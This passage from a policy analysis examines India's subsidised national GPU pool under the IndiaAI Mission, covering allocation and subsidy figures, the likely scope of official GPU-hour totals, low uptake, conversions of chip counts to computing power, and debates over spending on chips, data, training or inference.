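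| November 2025 | 22,754 allocated | 194 users | 440 | Centre for Society and Policy |
| Late 2025 | 21,986 allocated | Not given | 761 | Trade press |
| February 2026 | 15,114 in use | Just over 300 users | Not given | Takshashila Institution |
| May 2026 | Not given | Not given | 1,326 | IndiaAI |
| August 2026 | Not given | 237 projects | Not given | Prasada, to the lower house |
| October 2026 | Not given | 304 approvals | 1,275 | ThePrint's analysis |

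The 21,986 GPUs were 57.58% of the 38,183 then in the pool. The portal describes the accompanying ₹761 crore subsidy as "allocated", meaning the government has agreed to pay it if the users run their projects. The trade press called the money "disbursed", but the government can't have paid out that much, since the whole Mission had received only about ₹401 crore by February 2026.

The total subsidy was about ₹51 crore lower in October 2026 than in May, even though the Mission presumably kept approving projects, so some awards were evidently dropped from the totals. Users who don't start within 30 days lose their approvals, which may explain some of the fall, or ThePrint may have excluded some entries.

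The number of GPUs also fell by 6,872 between late 2025 and February 2026. More than half of that drop may be the 4,096 GPUs released when Sarvam's grant ended. Yotta was due to deliver the last of them on 10 July 2025, so a grant of five or six months would have ended in December or early January. The rest may only reflect the difference between GPUs allocated and GPUs in use.

Some of the GPUs the Mission had allocated by November 2025 may not have been installed. Providers had installed 17,300 by June and would have needed about 5,000 more to cover the allocations.

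Rajan Anandan, managing director of the investment firm Peak XV, gave a still lower number. He said India had fewer than 10,000 "active" GPUs at the end of 2025 and that the number had since risen tenfold, according to NDTV's *Affordablity Is Key To AI Success In India* (2026). His number covers the whole country, so if he was right about 2025, more than half of the pool's allocated GPUs were inactive. But "active" could mean several things, and the quotation includes no source for either figure.

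### The missing GPU-hours

The Mission had granted 237 projects 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to answers that Vaishnaw and Prasada gave Parliament in July and August 2026. The whole pool could supply that many GPU-hours in about ten days.

The total of 9.3 million hours can't include all the awards. Dividing the ₹761 crore subsidy by those hours gives ₹817 an hour, and using the total for May 2026 gives more than ₹1,400. Even the most expensive chip in IndiaAI's price guide costs about ₹400 an hour before any subsidy.

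The 9.3 million GPU-hours certainly exclude all or most of Sarvam's grant, because its bill would buy at least 14.5 million GPU-hours at the pool's H100 rates. ThePrint's breakdown helps identify what else is missing. The table shows what the average subsidy would be if the 9.3 million hours excluded different groups of users.

| Awards included | Subsidy (₹ crore) | Subsidy per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
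| All | 1,275 | ₹1,368 |
| All except foundation-model builders | 217 | ₹233 |
| All except foundation-model builders and government bodies | 58 | ₹62 |

Only the last figure is realistic, since a 40% subsidy on an H100 comes to ₹61 an hour. The official total therefore probably covers startups, researchers and students but leaves out the model builders and most of the government's own projects. The close match is partly luck, because the figure for hours dates from the summer and the one for subsidies from October.

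The total may also have a misplaced decimal point. If it were really 93 million hours, the average subsidy would be ₹137 an hour, which is plausible if the government pays the full bill for most of the large awards. Two ministers gave the same number, but both could have taken it from the same ministry document. An incomplete count seems more likely, because Prasada treated the 20 foundation-model proposals separately from the 237 projects in his answer.

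The Mission has granted much more than "ten days of the whole pool". If the model builders spent their ₹1,058 crore of subsidy on H100s at ₹153 an hour, they would get about 69 million GPU-hours if the subsidy paid the full price, or 173 million if it paid 40%. That is between two and a half and six months of the whole pool's time. They would get fewer hours on B200s, which cost more.

### Why uptake is low

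In October, an official blamed insufficient uptake on weak Indian demand. But later that month, founders and investors told Business Standard that they couldn't get GPUs quickly enough.

Part of that shortage is of GPU cards that companies want to own, which the pool doesn't offer. Gokul N A, founder of the robotics company CynLr, was talking about ordering such cards. Ashish Taneja, whose firm growX invests in CynLr, said an engineering team could lose a quarter waiting for one. A company that needs a card in its own equipment can't use time in somebody else's data centre instead. Their complaints show that Indian companies have uses for GPUs, but not that those companies would rent them from the pool.

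What users need GPUs for may matter more than how many they need. Kate estimated that more than 60% of the startups requesting access wanted GPUs for inference, although training still used about 80% of the GPU hours. Kanishk Agrawal, chief technology officer of the IT company Judge Group India, told Akshita Singh that his firm mainly fine-tuned and ran existing models.

The pool suits this kind of work poorly. A training run ends, but a chatbot has to keep running for as long as it has customers. Its developer needs to know that the GPUs will still be available next year at a similar price, particularly after promising customers a fixed price. A grant tied to a project's duration doesn't guarantee that. Shorter leases would make the problem worse, but it would exist even without the seven-day cap Kate described.

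Unsuitable chips are a weaker explanation. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads FSID CORE, an R&D arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said a major portion of the available GPUs were better for inference than for training the most advanced models. But nearly 80% of the chips approved in the first three rounds were H100s, H200s and B200s, all of which are suitable for training. He may have meant the chips that were actually running.

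A more serious limitation for large projects is that the GPUs are scattered. The providers' data centres are in cities including Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar, according to *इंडिया एआई मिशन का कार्यान्वयन* (2026), a ministry answer to the Lok Sabha, India's lower house. Half of the providers offer only about 1,000 chips each, often of several types. A team that needs 4,000 linked H100s has little choice but to use Yotta. The scattering would not deter a researcher who needs only eight GPUs.

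There is little evidence that the pool's service is unreliable. Subbarao mentioned past downtime at AIRAWAT, which is not part of the pool. IndiaAI requires the pool's providers to meet agreed service levels, but there seem to be no public records of whether they do.

The Takshashila Institution suggests that bureaucracy may be the main cause. It argues that a subsidy makes the government vet applicants more strictly to prevent waste, so users save money but lose time. This is plausible for small projects. A researcher who needs 100 hours on an H100 would pay ₹9,180 (about $98) after the subsidy, compared with $450 at Nebius's list price. A university laboratory may find it worth writing a proposal and waiting up to 45 days to save $352, but a startup with free credits from a cloud company probably wouldn't.

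Slow approval matters much less to a team that wants thousands of GPUs for months, and late installation is probably the bigger obstacle. After its selection, Sarvam waited about 11 weeks for Yotta to finish preparing its chips, longer than the committee would normally take to approve a request.

Uptake is also low because there are few large users. Sixteen approvals account for 83% of the subsidy, so thousands of GPUs can become idle when one or two teams finish training. Smaller users' awards are far too small to fill the gap. If the official 9.3 million hours cover most of these users, all their awards in the portal's first 17 months would keep the pool busy for only ten days.

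## How much computing 20,000 GPUs add

Nvidia's B200 GPU can do about 19 times as much arithmetic per second as its L4. The national pool includes both types, and Vaishnaw didn't say which he was promising, so his 20,000 GPUs could have doubled the pool's computing power or raised it by about 5%.

### Converting chips into one unit

A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers. A recent chip runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers and faster still with 4-bit ones. Manufacturers also quote speeds "with sparsity", which assume that half of a model's parameters are zero and arranged in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip them. Most training runs don't meet that condition, and the ordinary ("dense") speed is usually half the advertised one.

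The table uses dense 16-bit speeds, which are half the speeds NVIDIA lists with sparsity. NVIDIA lists the H100 SXM at 1,979 teraflops with sparsity, or about 0.99 petaflops dense, and the L4 at 242 teraflops, or 0.12 petaflops dense. It lists a board with eight B200s at 36 petaflops with sparsity, or 2.25 dense petaflops per chip. An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops.

| Chip | Petaflops per chip | Exaflops from 20,000 | Equivalent number of H100s |
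|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 2,400 |
| H100 SXM | 0.99 | 19.8 | 20,000 |
| B200 | 2.25 | 45.0 | 45,500 |

The same 20,000 B200s could also truthfully be rated at 360 exaflops, using 4-bit numbers with sparsity. The Indian government seems to have included sparsity in AIRAWAT's official rating of 200 petaflops, though with 16-bit numbers. The hardware seller Exxact lists the A100 at 624 teraflops on 16-bit numbers with sparsity, and 320 of them come to almost exactly 200 petaflops. Without sparsity, AIRAWAT would need about 36 days to train GPT-3, twice as long as its official rating implies.

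Arithmetic speed is a less reliable guide to inference. To produce each word or part of a word, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast it can generate text. An L4 reads 0.3 terabytes a second and an H100 reads 3.35. The B200 reads 8, according to a datasheet from NVIDIA (2026), or about 27 times as much as an L4.

Memory matters too. Sarvam's 30-billion-parameter model fits on one H100 but needs at least three L4s, which have 24 gigabytes each. Those L4s would have to exchange results over a connection of 64 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 between H100s.

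*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the world's leading machines, attributes their growth to both more chips and better ones. This is one reason to doubt that a count of chips alone is a good measure of progress.

### What the promise would add to the pool

The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same 16-bit speed. If all the H100s are the fast SXM version, the H100s, H200s and B200s in the pool after round three provide a total of 40.6 exaflops.

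The other 8,000 or so chips probably add between one and six exaflops. The low figure comes from counting every AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google chip, and every L40S, as an L4, and the high figure comes from counting each as an H100. That puts the pool at 42 to 47 exaflops, and the next table uses 44.

| What the 20,000 might be | Exaflops added | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| All L4s | 2.4 | 5% |
| All H100s | 19.8 | 45% |
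| The same mix as the existing pool | 23 | 52% |
| 17,000 B300s and 3,000 H100s | 41 | 94% |
| All B200s or B300s | 45 | 102% |

The fourth possibility is probably closest to what officials had in mind, because Yotta had offered 17,000 B300s in the fourth round, and the B300 has the same 16-bit speed as the B200. If so, the promise was more ambitious than it sounded, since it would have nearly doubled the pool's computing power while increasing the number of chips by only about half.

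The increase that can be traced on IndiaAI's list is much smaller. Even if each added TPU is as fast as an H100, the TPUs and E2E's extra H200s add only 6.5 exaflops, or 15%.

The existing 44 exaflops also included chips that weren't running. The day after Vaishnaw's briefing, Yotta said it had over 10,000 GPUs in production and that another 8,000 would go live within the next quarter, according to NE Herald's *Yotta's Mega AI Power Play*. The 8,000 were almost certainly Yotta's 8,192 B200s. If so, 21% of the pool's chips and about 42% of its nominal computing power weren't yet running when Vaishnaw described it.

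### Why scattered chips are worth less for training

In a common training method, many groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model and work on different pieces of text. Each group calculates how every parameter should change. The groups then average their changes, and none can begin the next step until it has the average.

One copy of a model the size of Sarvam's largest produces 210 gigabytes of changes at every step. A B200 machine can exchange up to 0.8 terabytes a second with other machines, so sending those changes takes well under a second at the rated speed.

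If half the machines were instead in Mumbai and half in Noida, connected by a 100-gigabit-per-second line, sending 210 gigabytes would take about 17 seconds. If the calculations for each step took ten seconds, the GPUs would sit idle much of the time, although software can reduce this idle time by sending some results while the chips are still calculating.

Mixing chip types causes a similar problem. A B200 finishes a given calculation in about 44% of the time an H100 takes, then has to wait for the H100 unless engineers give the B200 more of the work.

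Training across cities is still possible. Nvidia sells networking equipment for joining data centres, and engineers can design training so that distant groups of GPUs exchange results less often. But someone would have to pay for fast dedicated lines and get competing companies to run their machines as one system. The pool pays providers by the GPU-hour, which gives them little reason to do either.

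The Mission has bought linked capacity for at least one of its model builders. siliconindia's *E2E Networks Bags Rs 177 Crore GPU Allocation Order* describes an award of 13 million GPU-hours to Gnani, all supplied by E2E on one InfiniBand network, which connects machines at very high speed. Gnani's model was to have only 14 billion parameters. This award alone exceeds the official total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, further evidence that the total left out the model builders.

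### The largest cluster

The largest cluster supported by good evidence is the 4,096 H100s that Yotta provided to Sarvam. Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* reports that at least the last 2,592 are at Yotta's data centre in Navi Mumbai.

This cluster provides 4.1 exaflops, about 9% of the pool's approved computing power. It could train GPT-3 in less than a day at its rated speed, or in a little over two days at a more realistic 40% of that speed.

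Sarvam may not have used all 4,096 GPUs as one machine. Puri wrote in *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA* that Sarvam trained its models through Nvidia's cloud partners, "including Yotta", so other providers may have hosted some of the training. Still, a startup would have little reason to take so many GPUs from one company unless it wanted to link most of them.

IndiaAI's table also lists 8,192 H100s and 8,192 B200s for Yotta. If Yotta has linked all the B200s, they form a cluster more than four times as powerful as Sarvam's. But the table doesn't show how the chips are connected, and a provider can split a large batch among many customers or buildings.

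Yotta planned a still larger cluster at Greater Noida, near Delhi, with 20,736 B300s on a single InfiniBand network, due by August 2026. At 47 exaflops, it would slightly exceed the whole pool after round three. Yotta committed "over 10,000" of its GPUs to the Mission, fewer than the 17,000 in its round-four bid. Nvidia was to use part of the cluster for its own cloud service, under a four-year agreement worth more than $1 billion.

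There seems to be no public confirmation that the Greater Noida cluster is running. But in February, six months before Yotta expected to have the GPUs, Puri described Yotta's cloud as "powered by over 20,000 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs". Blackwell Ultra is the family name for the B300.

### Power

A server with eight B200s draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, including its ordinary processors, or about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU. Twenty thousand B200s would draw up to about 36 megawatts. The same number of L4s would draw about 1.4 megawatts, not counting the rest of their servers.

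Cooling takes additional power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) usually adds 40% for operators other than the largest cloud companies, which would bring the B200s to about 50 megawatts. Yotta's plan to put a similar number of newer chips in a 60-megawatt data centre suggests this is about right. w.media put India's total data-centre capacity at almost 1.5 gigawatts in 2025, so the country as a whole could accommodate 20,000 GPUs, though a particular provider might not have a suitable building.

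The largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division. In early November, Epoch AI estimated the power of its computing equipment at 946 megawatts, slightly less than that of an Amazon site at New Carlisle, but it had raised the estimate to 1,246 megawatts by the end of the month. The 20,000 B200s would need about 3% as much power. This comparison is approximate, because Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

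The gap in computing power is about the same. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, compared with 45,500 for 20,000 B200s. Adding those B200s to the existing pool would bring it to the equivalent of about 90,000 H100s, or 6% of Colossus 2.

That total would have been world-class quite recently. In August 2024, the month of the Mission's first tender, the largest single AI data centre had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. The record has since doubled every seven months.

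### The target of 200,000

The 200,000-GPU target that Vaishnaw announced on 27 February has no deadline or specified chip type. If all the GPUs were L4s, they would provide about 24 exaflops, little more than half the theoretical capacity of the existing 38,000 GPUs. If they were all B200s, they would provide 450 exaflops.

Singh estimated that India would need at least 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs for inference if 100 million to 200 million people used AI services (reported by Priyadarshini). That is at least one GPU for every 1,000 users. This ratio may be sensible for a particular model and chip, but a B200 can serve far more people than an L4, and a small speech model needs much less computing than a large model that reasons at length before answering.

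The chips' location also affects which workloads they suit. Angel One described the target as "a 200,000-GPU facility", which would suit large training runs if it meant one site. Singh expected private companies to contribute part of the total, so the chips seem more likely to be scattered across several sites, which can still work well for inference.

If the government counts chips that private companies own and use for their own business, it could get close to 200,000 without expanding the subsidised pool much. Yotta's and AM Intelligence's announced plans alone total about 125,000 GPUs.

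### Orders and working machines

The next table gives the computing power of the main projects on the same measure, dense 16-bit performance. Most of the large Indian figures are for chips that companies don't yet have.

| Project | Chips | Latest known status | Exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| National pool after round three | About 38,000, mixed | Approved, partly installed | 44 |
| Yotta, Greater Noida | 20,736 B300s | Due August 2026, unconfirmed | 47 |
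| Government system, Delhi | Not known | Ordered | Probably 0.6 to 1.1 |
| AM Intelligence, Hyderabad | 9,000 Rubins | Ordered, due early 2027 | 36 |
| Yotta's next purchase | 50,000 Rubins and 45,000 GB300s | Preparing to order in August 2026 | About 300 |
| Noetra, Japan | 27,500 Rubins | Planned purchase | 110 |
| Huawei, Horinger, China | Ascend chips | Working | Up to about 100 |
| Colossus 2, United States | Equivalent to 1.475 million H100s | Working | About 1,460 |

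Rubin is Nvidia's chip generation after Blackwell. A Rubin GPU has a preliminary rating of 4 dense petaflops, 1.8 times that of a B200, though Nvidia claims a fourfold gain for training with 4-bit numbers.

AM Intelligence, set up by the founders of the renewable-energy group Greenko, has the firmest of the private Indian plans. It has placed a binding order for 9,000 Rubins, which would provide nearly twice as much computing power as 20,000 H100s. But a US customer has already bought the initial capacity, according to Free Press Journal's *Indian Firm AM Intelligence Places Order For 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin*, so the chips may not be available to Indian developers even though they will be in India.

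Yotta's plan for 95,000 chips is less certain. Its chief executive told Business Standard in August that the company was "in the process of ordering" them for a 120-megawatt data centre in Delhi, which it hoped to open between May and August 2027. He put the cost of the Rubins and their networking at about $7.5 billion, or $150,000 per GPU.

Judging by AM Intelligence's power figures, the Delhi building may be too small for Yotta's order. Entrepreneur India's *AM Intelligence to Deploy One of Asia’s First NVIDIA Vera Rubin Clusters* reports that the company has allowed 30 megawatts for its 9,000 Rubins. At that rate, about 3.3 kilowatts each, Yotta's 50,000 Rubins would need about 167 megawatts, even without the 45,000 GB300s. Yotta may intend to use other sites as well, or AM Intelligence may have included a generous allowance for cooling.

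The government's own machine in Delhi is tiny by comparison. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* cites a parliamentary answer that puts it at about 1.1 exaflops without giving a number format. If that is a dense 16-bit figure, reaching it would take about 490 B200s. If the ministry counted sparsity, as it seems to have done for AIRAWAT, about 245 would be enough. If the figure is 4-bit with sparsity, it would take only 64 GPUs, in eight machines.

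The Delhi system's speed may not be directly comparable with that of the National Supercomputing Mission, which had 40 machines and 68 petaflops in September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). The Delhi figure is 16 times the total for all 40 machines, but scientists usually rate supercomputers on 64-bit numbers, which are much more precise, and an H100 reaches only 67 teraflops on those. If the 68 petaflops is a 64-bit figure, matching it would take about 1,000 H100s, probably more than the Delhi system contains.

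Japan's Noetra, a consortium led by SoftBank, announced in July that it would buy 27,500 Rubins to build an AI model for robots. The chips would provide about two and a half times the computing power of India's existing pool, but the first data centre is not due to open until June 2028.

China already has a working data centre comparable in computing capacity to India's pool. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, or fewer if Epoch AI was using its earlier estimate for Colossus 2. India's entire pool would have been roughly as powerful if all 20,000 promised GPUs had been B200s and every chip on the approved list had been running. China's national total must be considerably higher, since Horinger is one company's data centre.

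## Whether subsidised chips are the best use of the money

Even with 20,000 B200s added, the pool would have about 6% of the computing power of the largest American data centre. India can't match the biggest AI companies this way, so the subsidy has to be worth more than other uses of the money. Critics mostly suggest better data in Indian languages, a different split between large and small grants, or more help for companies that run models others have trained.

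### Chips or data

Nishant Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, compares building an AI system to cooking, with chips as the stove and data as the ingredients. He asks whether each would be supplied without public money, as economists ask of any subsidy. He argues that chips would be, because enormous companies are already competing to make computing cheaper. He adds that a GPU bought today will be outdated within a few years.

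Indian-language data, by contrast, is getting harder to collect. Machine-written text is filling the web, and models that learn from it lose rare words and regional usage first. Some languages are losing their last fluent speakers, along with knowledge that nobody has written down. Data-protection laws also make it more expensive to collect material made by people.

Sahdev would keep subsidising compute but spend any additional money on data. He wants the government to pay people to record languages that have no written corpus, and to scan court records, university theses and All India Radio's tapes. He also values the data from Bhashini, the government's language platform, which reportedly handled about 2.5 billion requests in 2026. He counts each request as a person submitting a sentence in an Indian language, but software can send requests in bulk, so the amount of useful material is probably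 smaller. He accepts that the government would have to settle questions of ownership and consent.

His main budget figure comes from Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution. *#146 Budget Analysis* (Reddy and Krishna, 2026) found that compute subsidies make up over 40% of the Mission's allocation and that the other pillars seem to be getting little funding. Reddy and Krishna suggest that the subsidy creates demand for Indian data centres and supports priority uses, which are currently mostly Indian models, and they don't argue for moving the money to data.

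Compute's 44% is also a share of the Mission's total outlay, a substantial part of which was still unspent in September 2025, according to officials cited in Business Standard's *Push for more AI funds*. The Mission therefore doesn't have to cut compute to fund data collection. Sahdev expects small programmes to suffer most when annual budgets shrink, which is plausible, but there seems to be no public breakdown of spending by pillar that would confirm it.

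The datasets pillar has about ₹200 crore for five years. Moving 5% of the compute budget to it would more than double that amount, and few users of the compute pool would notice the cut because uptake is weak.

The government also runs a data platform, AIKosh, which held 7,541 datasets and 273 AI models in February 2026, according to PIB. That count doesn't show how much text or speech the platform has in any particular language, which a model builder needs to know. Omprakash Subbarao of FSID CORE, who shares Sahdev's concern, told Akshita Singh that "50,000 H100s will not save you" if there is too little Indian-language text to train on.

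### Whether computing is getting cheaper

GPU rents mostly rose in 2026, although Sahdev calls the falling cost of AI the most reliable trend in the industry. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) tracked one-year contracts for H100s. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (Jeong, 2026) reported hourly H100 rents from the trading platform Ornn. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) compared posted on-demand prices for chips of different ages.

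| What was rented | Earlier price per GPU-hour | Later price per GPU-hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H100, hourly | $2.69 (August 2026) | $3.28 (September 2026) | +22% |
| Chips released since 2024 | $2.12 (October 2024) | $5.45 (November 2026) | +157% |
| Chips from 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) | +19% |
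| Older chips | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) | −40% |

Sahdev is right that old equipment becomes cheap to rent, but so far only very old equipment has. The H100 came out in 2022, and its rental price was still rising four years later. Part of the increase for the newest chips comes from the method, because the chips on sale in that group changed over the two years.

Memory has become much more expensive too. Revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while shipments rose about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. This implies that the average price was about four and a half times what it was a year earlier. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast that contract prices will rise another 10–15%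 in the fourth quarter. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

Sahdev's claim, however, is about the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability, and a newer chip does more in an hour. At Ornn's September prices, an hour of 16-bit computing at one petaflop cost about $3.31 on an H100 and $3.00 on a B200. Moving to the B200 saved about 9%, less than half the percentage by which the H100's price had risen in a month. Better software may have cut costs by far more, but he gives no figures for it.

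Prices may well fall again, and The Information found signs of this in late November. Even if they do, Sahdev's point about ageing chips doesn't apply well to the pool, because providers own nearly all the hardware and the government pays only for hours of use. His case for data doesn't depend on falling chip prices, because a university can train its model in 2028 instead of 2026, but nobody can record a speaker who has died.

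### Who needed cheaper access

Officials would reply that some laboratories can't pay the world price of computing. S. Krishnan of MeitY said the subsidy was meant to help researchers, startups, small businesses and students afford AI compute, Outlook Business reported. According to IndBiz's *Govt considering proposal to set up 25K GPUs*, experts thought before the Mission began that immediate access to a cluster of 1,000 GPUs might help Indian AI startups attract more investment. Rising GPU rents strengthen the affordability argument, since the same users would now pay more elsewhere.

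The case for subsidising chips is more convincing for universities than for startups. At the meetings Mohanty summarised in 2024, participants said that global cloud companies were meeting current demand and that startups and researchers preferred them for their convenience and support. Some startups complained that it was hard to move their data from one cloud company to another, which a subsidy on chips doesn't fix. Academics were clear that they needed dedicated machines for scientific research.

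Researchers, students and fellows have the best claim to cheap access, but by ThePrint's count they have received only 0.8% of the approved subsidies. Most of the spending therefore needs some other justification.

### A few large grants or many small ones

Hari Balaji, a technology consulting partner at EY India, thinks the government should give its subsidised GPUs to "a few deserving players". He told Akshita Singh that the benefits of scale grow disproportionately for the most advanced models, and suggested frontier startups, academic consortia and research laboratories as recipients. The Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of its annual Economic Survey, finds that training advanced models takes increasing amounts of capital, computing, data and energy, which favours a small set of firms.

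The Mission already does roughly what Balaji recommends, since 16 approvals for foundation-model builders account for 83% of the subsidy. But those awards are tiny by the standards of the leading AI companies. They average about ₹66 crore, enough for 4.3 million H100 hours at the full price of ₹153 an hour. Colossus 2 could supply that much computing in about three hours. Giving all ₹1,058 crore to one team would have bought the equivalent of about two days on Colossus 2.

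This budget can't take an Indian company to the AI frontier, even if it all goes to one team. Funding one team might still produce a better speech or language model than splitting the money into 16 awards, if officials choose the right team.

Subbarao prefers to allocate computing in tiers. Researchers working on safety or on software for many languages would get a baseline amount with very little paperwork. Startups whose products have public value would get an initial allocation, and more if they showed results. He worries that a first-come-first-served system rewards institutions that are good at writing proposals.

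A baseline tier would be cheap. Giving 1,000 researchers 1,000 hours each on an H100, with the government paying the whole bill, would cost ₹15.3 crore, or about 1.2% of the subsidies approved by October 2026. The government could fund this tier and still concentrate nearly all the rest as Balaji suggests. Subbarao evidently isn't against large awards, since he also wants commitments lasting several years for foundation-model developers.

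His upper tier would be harder to run. Officials would have to decide what counts as a result, and a small first allocation would be of little use to a startup that needs thousands of GPUs to produce one.

The Takshashila Institution proposes vouchers that users could spend on private clouds, through dashboards they already know. In return, users would have to release the resulting models and datasets openly. This would make both kinds of grant easier to justify, because other developers could build on the results even if the recipient failed. But a startup that has to give its model away has less to sell, and its investors might object. The government reportedly chose to take a small stake in Sarvam instead, which gives the public a share of any profit but doesn't give other developers the model.

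Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan would judge the policy by the depth of India's AI industry, including the companies that build inference infrastructure. They object to judging it by the number of companies selected or GPUs allocated. By their standard, Sarvam's success alone would not be enough, and neither would a thousand researchers with free GPU time but no companies to use their work.

### Training Indian models or running existing ones

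Abhijeet Kate, the digiCloud consultant who put inference at about 60% of demand, told Akshita Singh that fine-tuning makes up another quarter. That leaves about 15% for companies that train large models over long periods. Those few companies could still account for most of the 80% of GPU-hours that Kate attributes to training, because one large training run can use more GPU-hours than hundreds of chatbots.

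All of these are one consultant's estimates, and the portal's public list can't confirm them.

Other people in the industry describe similar priorities without giving numbers. Kanishk Agrawal of Judge Group India said building a large language model from scratch was impractical for many startups because it takes so much computing and high-quality data. Chaitra Vedullapalli, president of Women in Cloud, saw the strongest demand in Indian-language models, office assistants and applications for fields such as healthcare and farming. A startup could build most of these by adapting an existing model.

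The main argument for training Indian models is that India could lose access to foreign ones. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, then its newest model. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the Indian government responded by starting work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control. In November, it was considering asking sectors such as defence and aerospace to prioritise Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (Business Standard, 2026).

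The order is a serious argument against relying on a foreign company's service, but a weaker one against using foreign models. An Indian company can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and run it on machines in India, where no later order can switch it off. But developers may stop publishing their best models, and a defence ministry may reasonably distrust a model whose training it can't inspect. Indian models also depend on a foreign supplier, because about 90% of the chips in the pool after its first three rounds came from Nvidia, an American company.

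In *Sovereign AI*, Raj (2026) argues that the government should invest in people, financial reform, international cooperation and private innovation instead of building its own model. The Mission partly fits this advice, since much of its subsidy pays private startups to build models.

Reddy and Krishna describe a more modest purpose for these models, which is to let citizens use public services by speaking or writing in their own languages. In their account, the most advanced reasoning still happens in American and Chinese models. For example, an Indian speech model could take a farmer's question and pass it to a larger foreign model running in an Indian data centre. Such a service needs some training and a lot of inference.

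The subsidy rules favour training, if Outlook Business is right that only model builders can have their whole bill paid. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports that the government's AI programmes had produced 62 prototypes and 20 deployed applications by August 2026. If those applications attract many users, somebody will have to pay for inference every month, long after the training grants end.

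### The proposed ₹20,000 crore fund

The government may soon have much more to spend. Jagran's *20 हजार करोड़ के AI फंड* (2026) describes a proposed National Frontier AI and Compute Fund of ₹20,000 crore, about $2.1 billion. In late September the central government had not yet set the fund's rules, and no approval seems to have been publicly announced by early December. It is unclear how many years the money would cover and whether it would come on top of the Mission's budget.

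There is reason for caution about reports of extra money for the Mission, because an earlier one was disputed. In September 2025, people in the industry told Business Standard that talks were under way to double the Mission's budget, but a senior official said the ministry had received no such proposal and was not considering one.

The fund would be nearly twice the Mission's entire outlay. At the round-four rate, it could pay the full price of running 20,000 B200s around the clock for almost four years. But Basis Point Insight puts the cost of one large technology company's GPUs at $32–52 billion, 15 to 24 times the size of the fund, and argues that India can't win by owning computing at scale.

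The fund's name suggests that it would favour chips over data. The word "frontier" also suggests a preference for training over inference and for large grants over small ones, because nobody can train a frontier model with a small grant. But the fund's rules could set different priorities. Reserving 1% of the fund for data would match the Mission's entire five-year datasets budget.

Pressure from the states could also spread the money more widely than the name implies. KBS Sidhu, a former senior civil servant in Punjab, has urged his state to set up an AI office and submit projects before the rules are final, so that it can claim a share for crop advice, water management and Punjabi-language models. If other states do the same, the government will find it hard to give most of the money to a few companies.

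Sidhu wrote to Vaishnaw on 28 September asking for six accountability standards for the fund, including annual reports to Parliament. He also asked the government to publish quarterly figures on how much of India's existing AI computing capacity is in use. Those figures would show how many GPUs are idle before the government pays for more.
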